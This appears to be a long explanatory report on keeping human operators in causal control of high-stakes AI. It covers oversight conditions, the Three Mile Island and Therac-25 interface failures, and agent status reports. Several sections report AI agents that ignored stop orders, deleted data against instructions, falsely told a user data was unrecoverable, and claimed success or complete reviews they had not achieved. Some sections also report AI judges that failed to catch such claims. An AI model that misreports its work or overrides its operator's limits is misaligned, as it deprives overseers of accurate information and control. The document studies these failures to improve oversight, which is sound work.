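# Keeping People in Causal Control of High-Stakes AI: Interfaces, Uncertainty and Explanation

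## What it means for a person to control an AI system

Hospitals, factories, transport companies and software teams use artificial intelligence (AI) to score risks, raise alarms and recommend actions, and increasingly to carry out those actions. In most of these places, a person stays formally in charge. For example, a doctor countersigns the risk score, an engineer approves the change to a server, or a supervisor watches a fleet of driverless vehicles. This arrangement is usually called human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as one or more people deliberately monitoring an AI system, and intervening when needed, to reduce its risks sufficiently.

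A person who signs off on an AI system's output does not necessarily control the system. They may be unable to change the output or its effects, or they may not know what a change would do. For example, a doctor may be able to overrule a risk score but only guess whether doing so would help the patient.

An *operator* is the person who uses, supervises or can overrule an AI system while it is in use. The *interface* is everything through which the operator learns about the system and acts on it, including the screen, alarm, log, stop button and chat window. A use is *high-stakes* when a wrong or late decision can cost lives, health, livelihoods or something else that is hard to restore. The operator has *causal control* when they can change the outcome by acting, and know well enough what each available action would do. This definition is close to the notion of agency in *Human Agency, Causality,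 and the Human Computer Interface in High-Stakes Artificial Intelligence* (Hattab, 2026), whose thesis is that such control matters more than trust. For Hattab, a user is the causal agent of an event if they can form an intention, act on it, and then perceive and understand the result.

A person's control over an AI system depends on who the organisation allows to act, as well as on the interface. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes Susan, a fictional nurse based on the experiences of several real ones. She spends a week looking for someone on staff who can override the AI system that sets the shifts, finds no one, and works the shift. A clearer interface would not help her unless the hospital also gave someone the authority to override the system.

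### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives the most useful account of what an operator needs. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be chiefly the reduction of risk. They consider an overseer effective, meaning that the person can be relied on to avert a risk, if and only if four conditions hold. There must be an action that would avert the risk (*causal power*). The overseer must know that the danger is near and which action would help (*epistemic access*), be able to decide on that action and carry it out (*self-control*), and want to do so (*fitting intentions*). Each condition can fail while the others are more or less intact.

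The first requirement for control is causal power, the ability to influence the system. An operator who sees a factory robot's arm swinging towards a worker and immediately hits the stop button lacks this power if the wire behind the button is broken. Sterz and colleagues call such a control a "pseudo-option" because the person only seems able to influence the system. The amount of power needed depends on the task. A factory robot may need a stop button or manual controls, whereas with a tool that assesses university applications, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the recommendation and report the problem to the supplier.

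Software has dead buttons too. In February 2026 Summer Yue, whom Krebs on Security (2026) identifies as director of safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" lab, gave an AI agent called OpenClaw access to her email and told it to suggest deletions but carry out none until she said so. It began deleting emails in bulk. Willison (2026) reproduces her post and describes the screenshot, which shows that between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing and then told it three times to stop, while it kept issuing commands. She had to run to the computer it was working on. By her account, the inbox was so large that the agent had to compact (shorten) its working text to make room, and it lost her original instruction in the process. This explains why the deleting began, but not why three plain orders to stop had no effect, which is more worrying for an operator. The chat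 window looked like a control, and Yue discovered that it didn't work only when she tried to use it. A dead button usually leaves operators mistaken about how much control they have, as well as without the control they were counting on.

An operator can also lack power because of rank. Euronews (2025) reports the case of Adam Hart, an emergency nurse at a Dignity Health hospital in Henderson, Nevada, where software raised an alert that a new patient might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The protocol called for a large dose of intravenous fluids. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, realised that her kidneys could not cope, and warned that the fluid might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert. According to OR Manager (2025), the pressure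 on him lasted until a physician stepped in. Hart knew the danger, was paying attention and wanted to protect the patient. He could still have refused, at some risk to himself, and Sterz and colleagues distinguish merely unattractive options from fake ones. But an override is weak if it depends on a nurse defying an order, and in this case it was weak because the protocol treated the alert as an order.

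An operator can have a working stop button but lack epistemic access. Suppose the screen shows normal operation while a worker stands in a spot that the robot's sensors miss. Even an alert, well-meaning operator has no reason to press the button. According to Sterz and colleagues, an overseer may need to understand what the system is doing, what state it is in, the possible risks and benefits, the available means of influence, the effects of each intervention, and which of those effects are most desirable. This knowledge doesn't have to be perfect, only sufficient for the purpose. A display can easily tell the operator a good deal about the machine but little about the effects of intervening.

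*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* illustrates a failure of self-control with a person who supervises a fleet of autonomous vehicles. The display is accurate, the remote brake works, and the supervisor wants to prevent accidents, but the job is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. The same failure occurs in busier work with AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on the user's behalf. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which an agent asks for permission so often that the user stops paying close attention to what they are approving. In both cases, the fault lies in the design of the job, which requires a kind of attention that people cannot sustain, and not in the person's character.

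A racist overseer of a university admissions system lacks fitting intentions when they deliberately overwrite results that rank people of colour highly. This overseer has plenty of power, knowledge and self-discipline, but uses them to cause the harm that oversight should prevent. Milder cases are probably more common. A personnel manager's duty to correct unfairness in a hiring tool can conflict with their duty to invite only the candidates who look best. Sterz and colleagues also suspect that an employee who has to report each override will sometimes let a wrong output stand if they expect to have trouble justifying the change.

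Causal control, as defined above, corresponds to causal power and epistemic access, the two conditions that an interface designer can most directly supply. Among the factors that affect oversight, Sterz and colleagues list five technical features: options to intervene, adaptability, an understandable system, interpretable inputs and outputs, and a preselection of the outputs to review. They link all five to causal power or epistemic access and none to self-control or intentions, which in their scheme depend on training, motivation, fatigue and the design of the job. Mitchell and colleagues would give the interface a larger role by having developers build in deliberate points of friction that make the operator stop and think. That seems right, at least for agents, where the interface itself produces the stream of approval requests.

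The four conditions rest on argument, not experiment, and depend heavily on the words "sufficient" and "fitting". Knowledge is sufficient if it is enough to achieve the objective, so a designer cannot use the definition to work out how much to show. Sterz and colleagues say this vagueness is intentional, because a factory and an admissions office need different amounts of knowledge, and they treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. They add that linking particular design features to particular conditions will in some cases take considerable empirical research. Gaube and colleagues instead judge effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe. A designer can use both approaches, measuring harm to detect failing oversight and checking the four conditions to look for the cause.

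### Trust, presence and legal responsibility

Trust, which is easily confused with control, is an attitude towards a system, while control depends on what the operator's actions can do and on what the operator knows about them. An airline passenger may trust the autopilot completely without having any control over it, and a test engineer may control a machine well despite distrusting it. More trust is not always better. In the research that Sterz and colleagues review, some people relied too heavily on automated systems and missed their errors, while others trusted a system too little, or themselves too much, and overrode correct outputs. An interface that reveals a fault ought to lower the operator's trust at that moment.

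A person can take part in a decision process without controlling it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that someone who must click "approve" for every decision, but does so without real judgement, is necessary to the process yet oversees nothing. They add that someone outside the process who has a working veto may oversee it well. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) takes the same view of routine approval.

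The distinction has consequences in European law. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". Baum and Laux argue that, as worded, this test depends on whether a human was present in the chain of decision, so a perfunctory click can satisfy it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets a higher standard by requiring that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively. Among other things, they must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and halt the system in a safe state. Sterz and colleagues find causal power, epistemic access and self-control in these requirements, but little that corresponds to fitting intentions, because the law deals with actions. They also note that the article requires overseers to be able to interpret the output but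 does not mention the input. This gap matters for interfaces because an operator who cannot see that the system received the wrong patient's blood test has little chance of catching the error.

Formal responsibility for an AI system is poor evidence of control over it, because a contract or a hospital rule can make an operator answerable for an outcome without giving them any influence over it. Gaube and colleagues call this an illusion of human control: people carry the responsibility but lack the agency to prevent harm. Sterz and colleagues require causal power, epistemic access and self-control for *moral* responsibility, and they describe effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They warn against applying this account to law, where definitions of responsibility vary between fields and countries. On their account, the operator with the broken stop button is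 not morally responsible for failing to stop the arm, even if stopping it is part of their job description.

### Observing and intervening

Knowing what an action would do is often the hardest part of causal control to provide, because records show what happened under past decisions, while an operator usually wants to know what would happen under a different one. For example, a hypothetical hospital might have 2,000 pneumonia patients, 200 of whom also have asthma.

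| Patients | Sent to intensive care | Sent to the ward | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 180, of whom 9 died (5%) | 20, of whom 6 died (30%) | 200, of whom 15 died (7.5%) |
| Without asthma | 360, of whom 18 died (5%) | 1,440, of whom 144 died (10%) | 1,800, of whom 162 died (9.0%) |

In the right-hand column, 7.5% of the asthma patients died of pneumonia, compared with 9.0% of the others, which makes asthma look protective. In the ward column, the asthma patients died three times as often as the others. Both sets of figures are correct, because the doctors in this hospital regard asthma as dangerous and send 90% of asthma patients to intensive care, compared with 20% of everyone else. Intensive care works so well that the asthma patients have a lower death rate overall.

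A model trained on these records can use asthma as an input but not the place of treatment, because it has to produce its score before anyone decides where the patient goes. It will give asthma patients the lower risk. This forecast is correct if the doctors carry on as before, in which case about 7.5% of the next asthma patients will die. Forecasting what will happen if nobody changes anything is called *observing*.

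Suppose instead that the hospital uses the score to decide who needs intensive care, and moves the "low-risk" asthma patients to the ward. That is *intervening*, and the old forecast no longer applies, because these patients no longer get the treatment that kept their death rate low. If the ward's 30% death rate held for the 180 asthma patients who went to intensive care, 54 of them would die instead of 9. This estimate assumes that the 20 asthma patients on the ward were otherwise much like the 180, which can't be checked from the table. If the doctors had kept the frailest patients on the ward because intensive care could do little for them, 30% would overstate the danger to the rest. The operator in this hospital has the causal power to move a patient with one click, but the score doesn't show how the move would change that patient's risk of dying.

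The numbers in the table are invented, but the pattern comes from a real project. In the mid-1990s a large American study tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the study and reanalyses some of its data. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they scored 0.86 on a measure of how reliably a model ranks a patient who died above one who survived (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect), against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method. But a less accurate system, which expressed what it learned as readable rules, produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. The paper's explanation, which the invented table also uses, is that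 asthma patients usually went straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment brought their death rate below the average.

The researchers decided against using the neural networks on patients. They could have fixed the asthma problem, for instance by retraining without asthma patients, but they worried that the networks might have learned other harmful patterns that nobody could see. For example, if pregnant women had also received more intensive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home. The researchers used logistic regression instead, which had learned the same asthma pattern but as a single visible weight that a person could set to zero or reverse.

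The reanalysis covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died, and used a newer kind of model with a separate readable curve for each input. It found the asthma pattern again, along with two others that the original study had not recognised. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care. They warned that people may be tempted to interpret readable models causally, although the models still rest on correlation. The fix for the asthma curve, deleting it or redrawing it by hand, came from medical knowledge that the data did not contain.

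The intensive-care explanation may be less firmly established than the usual retelling implies. The 2015 paper presents it as fact, but Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the team showed the rule to the doctors at a project meeting, and that they thought it "probably" reflected faster admission and stronger treatment, along with patients who watch their breathing and seek help sooner. This was a plausible judgement by people who knew the wards. Caruana also observes that the same model could be right for one user and wrong for another. An insurer setting prices should keep the pattern, because it wants to know how many asthma patients will die under the care they now receive. A doctor deciding whom to admit should not act on the pattern, because the decision would change that care.

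Anyone who designs or judges an interface for such decisions first has to check that it shows the true state of the system. The next steps are to measure and show the model's uncertainty, combine the operator's judgement with the model's, work out what the operator can learn from a score for each input, and explain what an intervention would change. The last steps are to make sure the controls take effect, fit the parts together in one design, and test whether the operator and the AI decide better together than either does alone.

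## Check that the interface reports the true state of the system

The *system state* is the actual condition of the machine, the task or the surroundings. Operators rarely see it directly. They infer it from an indicator, such as a light, a number or a sentence, and that inference can be wrong even when the indicator works as designed. Two accidents from long before today's AI show how this happens.

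### The valve light at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, pressure rose in the cooling system of a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but stuck open when the pressure fell, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room led the operators to believe that the valve had closed. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the light showed only that a signal to close had gone to the valve.

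Emergency pumps started automatically. The operators had learned to rely on the water level in a tank called the pressurizer, and they feared that the whole system was filling with water, so they cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the reactor core then lay uncovered for long periods and suffered severe damage. The Commission found that the core would have escaped damage, despite the stuck valve, if the operators had left the pumps alone.

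The light was itself a safety improvement. The relief valve had stuck open about a year earlier, and the plant added the light afterwards, according to the President's Commission. The people running the plant therefore had a reason to want the valve's position on the panel, but the light they installed showed the command sent to the valve.

The control room did offer an independent reading, the temperature of the pipe beyond the relief valve, which rises when coolant escapes through the valve. The plant's procedures required operators to shut a backup valve once the pipe exceeded 130°F. But the pipe had been well above that temperature for weeks without anyone shutting the backup valve, and the operators lacked adequate information about how hot it should get after the relief valve opened, so a high reading did little to help them recognize a new problem.

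Other features of the control room made the problem worse. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. A shift supervisor testified that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit in the room. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, several instruments went off their scales, and the printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed. The operators could read the coolant's pressure and temperature, but nothing on the panel directly indicated that this combination meant the water was turning to steam.

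Other investigations attributed the accident to operator error. The President's Commission agreed that the operators' actions had turned an incident into a serious accident, but investigated why they acted as they did. It found poor training, confusing procedures, a badly designed control room, and warnings from earlier incidents that never reached the people who needed them. It would therefore be too strong to say that a light caused the accident, but all the commissioners agreed that a few fairly cheap improvements to the control room would have made the accident much easier to manage.

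### "Malfunction 54" on the Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that could treat patients with either X-rays or electrons. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave several patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the best-documented cases, which happened at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas.

On 21 March 1986, an experienced operator there typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed the return key several times to keep the other values. The screen displayed "verified" and "beam ready", and she turned the beam on. The machine shut down, displaying "Malfunction 54" and a reading of 6 dose units delivered out of the 202 she had requested. It classed the event as a "treatment pause", the less serious of its two kinds of stop. She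 was used to these pauses, so she pressed "P" for "proceed", and the machine stopped again with the same message and low reading.

The patient was lying in a shielded room. The first burst felt like an electric shock or hot coffee poured on his back, and he was getting up to find help when the operator pressed "P". She couldn't see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. Later simulations suggested that he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, instead of the prescribed 180. He died of complications five months later. In April, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, and the machine displayed the same code. That patient died within three weeks.

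The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could reproduce the fault, which depended on typing speed. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets. If the operator changed the mode in that time, the part of the software that controlled the beam settings missed the change, while another part moved the equipment in the beam's path to suit the new mode. The software apparently did not check that the beam settings matched the equipment. The screen showed the corrected prescription as the operator had typed it, and she had every reason to believe that it described the machine's actual state.

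The other messages on her screen were also misleading. *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to the investigation, explains that operators set some values by hand in the treatment room and then typed them again at the console, where the machine compared the two and displayed "verified" if they matched. When operators complained that this took too long, the manufacturer let them copy the values across with the return key. A copied value always matches the original, so the machine displayed "verified" even if nobody had checked it.

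The radiation overwhelmed the sensors that measured the dose, so the screen showed a huge overdose as an underdose. The software did not warn the operator when the sensors passed their limit. A sheet on the side of the machine explained "Malfunction 54" as a "dose input 2" error, and a technician from the manufacturer later testified that this meant a dose that was either too high or too low. The operator's manual did not explain the codes at all.

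Frequent malfunctions also got operators used to ignoring the machine's messages. After a treatment pause, they could resume with one key up to five times before the machine forced a full reset. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 underdose malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had stopped reacting to malfunction messages. She said her instructors had spoken of "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

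### Separate faults need separate repairs

These displays had different faults, which need different remedies. The valve light and the Therac's prescription screen both showed a command as if it were the resulting state, and the remedy is a sensor that measures the result. An extra sensor would not have helped the operator puzzling over "Malfunction 54", who needed a message warning of a possible overdose and instructing her to check the patient before continuing.

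Every alarm in an alarm flood may be accurate. The operators at Three Mile Island had no ranking of the alarms, and adding one more correct alarm to the hundred would have made their job harder. When a measurement is beyond an instrument's range, the display should report "off scale" instead of the last or lowest number it can produce. The dose reading of 6 is the best argument for this, because a blank display would have been safer.

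A *mode error* occurs when someone does what would be right in one mode of a machine while the machine is in another. Sarter and Woods analysed such errors in aircraft cockpits in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995). Simple devices change mode only when a person switches them, so the person just has to remember the current setting. Automated flight systems also change mode on their own, for instance on reaching a chosen altitude, so pilots have to keep track of changes that nobody commanded, and the typical error becomes failing to step in. The Therac-25 was worse in one respect, because its screen showed a mode that only one part of the machine had adopted. A "current mode" label would not have solved this unless it was based on the actual settings of both parts.

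An older model, the Therac-20, contained the same software error, but its separate protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the error was only a nuisance. A physicist at the University of Chicago found the error after fuses blew whenever a new class of students started editing prescriptions in unusual ways. Protection like this, which does not depend on the operator reading the screen correctly, is the best kind where a designer can provide it.

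### Norman's case against silent automation

Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, argued that such accidents come from poor feedback rather than too much automation. One of his cases was a China Airlines 747 that slowly lost power from its outer right engine in 1985. The plane would have swung to the right, but the autopilot kept correcting for the loss until it could correct no further. The crew then had no time to work out what was wrong, and the plane rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it.

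Norman imagines the same flight with the first officer steering by hand. The officer would probably have mentioned having to correct more and more, and the captain would have started looking for the reason. The captain has handed over the steering in both versions, but the autopilot makes its corrections without reporting them. Norman also describes a 1979 crash that automation did not cause. A commuter plane came in too low on Cape Cod, and the first officer did not realise that the captain was incapacitated, because this captain rarely answered anyway.

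Designers understandably leave out feedback because the automation works without it. A device that meets its specification looks finished, and the operator needs the feedback only when the device fails. But making the information visible is not enough. In another of Norman's cases, an autopilot masked a fuel leak by turning the control wheel to keep the plane level. The wheel was in full view, but nobody noticed it had turned until the flight engineer mentioned an odd fuel reading. Norman later took part in an informal replay of the leak in a flight simulator, and the flight engineer there missed the wheel too, despite having read the incident report.

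Norman's argument rests on a few accident reports and a thought experiment rather than a controlled comparison. He also admitted that nobody yet knew how to build the feedback he wanted, which would inform the crew continually without nagging them, and he thought adding more alarms was the wrong approach. But it is hard to dispute his main point that automation that compensates silently uses up the time in which an operator could still have intervened.

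Norman wanted a machine that would comment on its work as a good colleague does. AI agents now do this fluently. But the first officer's remark would come from feeling the controls, whereas an agent can produce an equally natural remark that isn't based on any observation of the system.

### When the agent writes its own status report

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted his live database, although he had told it not to change anything. The deletion was a failure of permissions, but the interface also failed, because the agent then told him that he could not restore the data. Lemkin tried the restore function anyway, and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still recover.

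An agent usually finishes a job with a report of what it has done, and many users look at no other indicator. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such reports with the logs of 5,851 real programming sessions. The surrounding software records these logs, not the agent. The median session contained 59 actions and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven.

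It is reasonable to keep the reports short, because nobody would read one that listed 59 actions. But about a third of the claims were about outcomes, which users most need to check and a log of actions is least able to confirm. In one session the agent reported "All tests pass", but the log showed only searches through the test files and no test run. In another it reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the code, but the log ended with a status check. The more an agent had departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. Much like the valve light, such a report presents an intention as a result. We can't tell from the study how often such claims are false, because the AI model that matched claims to log entries agreed poorly with a human coder and was too lenient towards the agents.

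Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured the false claims directly. Advani uses the term *false success* for cases where an agent reports a task as done but the records it was meant to change show otherwise. For example, an airline agent may tell a customer that $686 has been refunded to their card when the database has no refund. The main data were 9,876 recorded runs of simulated customer service by eight families of models. A program compared the database at the end of each run with the state the task required.

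The agents failed in 1,730 of these runs. In 616 of the failures (36%), the agent claimed success in its closing message. In another 44%, it admitted that it could not finish or handed the case over. The remaining messages were ambiguous. The agents therefore falsely claimed success in about 6% of all runs, and nothing in the closing message distinguishes those runs from successful ones. The share of failures that ended in a false claim ranged from 13% for the best model to 79% for the worst.

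A second set of 1,879 runs addressed the objection that the labels depended on the agents' wording. In these runs, the agents used simulated apps for activities such as shopping, payments and music, and entered "success" or "fail" in a database field when they finished. All 1,879 runs failed, but the agents entered "success" in 75.8% of them. That figure covers only two agent designs that sometimes reported failure. Two other designs always entered "success", so their entries gave no information about whether a run had succeeded.

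The rate of false success also depended on the kind of task. It was 45% of failures for airline tasks and 48% for retail tasks, where only the agent could change the records. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could also check the state, and the rate was 3%. The customer's ability to check may explain the lower rate, but Advani treats this as a hypothesis, and the 3% rests on 15 cases in a single domain, which may differ from the other two in other ways. The hypothesis is plausible, and a designer could test it with little effort.

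Many companies would try to catch false success by having another AI model read the transcript and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges with several sets of instructions. None scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones on the ranking measure from the pneumonia study, where 0.5 is chance. Giving the judges the full task requirements did not help. They scored between 0.18 and 0.30 at telling false successes from honest failures, far worse than chance, because they took a confident closing message as evidence of completion and an honest admission as evidence of failure. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have long since surpassed. Current judges may do better, but they would still be reading an account of the work.

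A much simpler program, which learned the typical wording of false successes, scored higher, at 0.83. When Advani used it to pick the most suspicious 10% of runs for a person to review, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best AI judge. Half of its warnings were false alarms. It also depended on the vocabulary of one domain, and its score fell below 0.70 when Advani moved it between airline and retail tasks. It is a reasonable way to decide which runs to review first, but an operator who wants to know whether a refund exists should have a screen that queries the refund records.

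Agents also misreport how much work they have done. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models five reviewing jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, and used the logs to check which files each agent had opened. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. The agents left at least one required file unopened in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. Each set of files fitted into every model's context window, so lack of space can't explain this.

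In 80.4% of these incomplete runs, the final report was misleading. The agent claimed a complete review in 52.8% of the incomplete runs and didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%. The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to gaps missed the most, 77%, but their users knew that someone still had to check the files. An honest report is therefore useful because it lets the operator act, even when the agent's work is poor.

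Smyth and colleagues tested only five jobs, which they made long and tangled because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the 67.9% should not be taken as a rate for everyday use. Better models will not necessarily fix the problem. In their data, the more capable models were about as likely as the others to mislead once they had left a file unread. Training aimed at the problem has not solved it so far. OpenAI gave an earlier model, o3, impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure, to try to stop it from making false claims about its own work. The three GPT-5.6 models in the study came out after that, and their reports were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

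A model's written reasoning is also not a reliable record of what it has done. In Advani's data, the model with the highest rate of false success was one that reasons at length before answering. Its reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had.

### Whether operators notice

People don't reliably catch these errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that operates a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The standard display listed every step the agent took, with summaries and screenshots. In the first study, one participant added two side dishes to a pizza order. The log recorded three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed two. In a harder task, comparing aquarium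 ticket prices, 10 of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common reason was that the agent did not find the youth price and estimated it, which only half of the affected participants noticed.

The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the steps, and 65% when they saw a checklist of the answer's requirements along with the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, which may explain part of the gap. Several participants said they accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable and resembled what they would have done themselves.

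For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into a new display and linked each item to the evidence for it. Participants judged 77% of the answers correctly, compared with 73% on the old display, but with so few people, the true effect on accuracy could be a sizeable gain or a moderate loss. They found errors about 40 seconds faster. But when they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6. This may be partly because the researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick, which made the claim look verified.

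Programmers also seem to overlook errors that their tools do not report. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not catch. The participants knew that passing these tests did not guarantee correct code. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

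In 65 of the 71 cases, people did some checking beyond the required tests, so laziness does not explain the result. But the checking was often the wrong kind, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with one charge and an equal refund would have exposed this, because the balance should be zero. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that revealed the defect, but in five of those they looked at it and did not see what it meant. Those who fixed a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it.

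A visible failure made people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task in which the tests had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this result is only suggestive. If it holds up, a mostly reliable agent is hard to supervise, because each success reduces the caution that the last failure produced.

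Experienced users seem to know that they are badly placed to notice serious failures. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, surveyed 73 of them about 23 ways an agent can fail its user, and the failures they rated as more severe were also the ones they thought were harder to notice. The survey didn't measure what users actually notice, but their opinions agree with what happened in the programming study.

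### Where the comparison with a valve breaks down

Many of the things that agents report can be checked directly, just as a sensor can read a valve's position. A database query can show whether a refund was recorded, and a log can show whether anyone ran the tests. For claims like these, an unreliable agent presents the designer with the same problem as the valve light, and the same solution works, which is to have the interface show the measured state.

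When a model classifies a scan as showing no tumour, by contrast, there is usually no way to check the diagnosis at that moment. The answer may come from a biopsy next week or from the patient's health next year. It may never come if treatment changes the course of the illness in the meantime. An interface can accurately display a wrong output, and fixing the display won't correct the model's error. The same limit appeared on a small scale in Smyth and colleagues' reviewing jobs, where even the agents that opened every file missed about a third of the planted defects. An accurate record of opened files would not have revealed any of the defects they missed.

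An AI agent's reports are also harder to interpret than the valve light. The light always meant the same thing, and an engineer could have learned what it meant by tracing the wire once. An agent's words have no fixed connection to the state of the system. It may write "Your refund has been processed" after a real confirmation in one run and after no confirmation in the next. Inspecting the design once is therefore not enough, and the interface has to compare the claim with the record every time, or at least whenever a mistake would be serious.

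Even a diagnosis depends on facts that the interface can check immediately, such as whose scan the model received, when it was taken, whether any inputs were missing and which version of the model produced the result. Confirming them does not show that the diagnosis is right, but an error in any of them is a good reason to distrust it.

### An audit of the indicators

A designer or assessor can check each indicator on an interface by asking what it measures, what operators think it means, and what independent reading would reveal a difference between the two.

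| Indicator | What it measures | What operators take it to mean | Independent reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve light at Three Mile Island | A signal to close went out | The valve is closed | A position sensor on the valve |
| Prescription on the Therac-25 screen | What the operator typed | How the machine is set up | Sensors on the magnets and the equipment in the beam's path |
| Therac-25 dose reading | Sensor output, up to the sensor's limit | The dose the patient received | A sensor with a wider range; a working intercom |
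| Agent's message "Your refund has been processed" | Text that the model generated | The refund exists | A query to the payment records |
| Agent's message "All tests pass" | Text that the model generated | The final code passed its tests | The test program's own output for that version |
| Agent's message "I reviewed every file" | Text that the model generated | Nothing important was missed | The log of opened files, for coverage only; a second review, for quality |
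| Green tick beside a requirement | The agent reported meeting it | Someone verified it | The source page or record itself |
| Diagnosis or risk score | The model's output for the inputs it received | The patient's condition | The patient's record, for the inputs; for the condition, often only a later test |

The second column has to come from the wiring or the code, because the label on the screen misled people. The third has to come from the operators. Asking them what they would do if the indicator changed is more informative than asking whether they understand it.

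An entry in the last column counts only if the reading is obtained independently of the indicator it checks. Asking an agent whether it is sure does not qualify, and neither does a "verified" message based on comparing a value with its own copy. The reading must also look different when something is wrong, which the hot pipe at Three Mile Island did not, and the operator must be able to see it when deciding. Adam Hart, the emergency nurse, saw his patient's dialysis catheter, which gave him an independent reading, but the sepsis protocol did not take account of it.

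The most direct test is to cause a failure on purpose and see whether the interface reports it. In a safe copy of the system, the assessor can block the database so that a refund fails, or remove a file that the agent needs. If the indicator still shows success, it is measuring something other than the outcome. If a check is possible but nobody has run it, the interface should display "not checked". For coding agents, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich similarly suggest marking every claimed outcome that has no verifying action in the log.

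For some indicators, including most diagnoses and forecasts, the assessor will find no reading that could show in time whether the output is correct. The interface should present such outputs as judgements that may be wrong, and the operator needs to know how likely an error is.

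## Measure and show how uncertain the model is

A model may give two patients the same 50% chance of having a disease for different reasons. Half of all people with the first patient's symptoms may have the disease, while the model's training data may include hardly anyone with the second patient's symptoms. The first kind of uncertainty, called *aleatoric*, comes from chance or noise in the cases themselves, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. The second kind, called *epistemic*, comes from limits in the model or its training data, and more or better data can reduce it.

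Kaplan, Cerutti and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Aware AI ML*, picture the training cases as points on a map. A forecast near 50% has plenty of evidence behind it if the new case lands among many points of both classes, but any forecast is little more than a guess if the case lands far from every point. An operator who sees only "50%" can't tell which situation produced it.

### Splitting the uncertainty with a committee of models

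One common method trains a committee of models on somewhat different samples of the data and measures how much they disagree. The unit is the bit, and the measure is *entropy*. If a model gives the probability p to "yes" on a yes-or-no question, the entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

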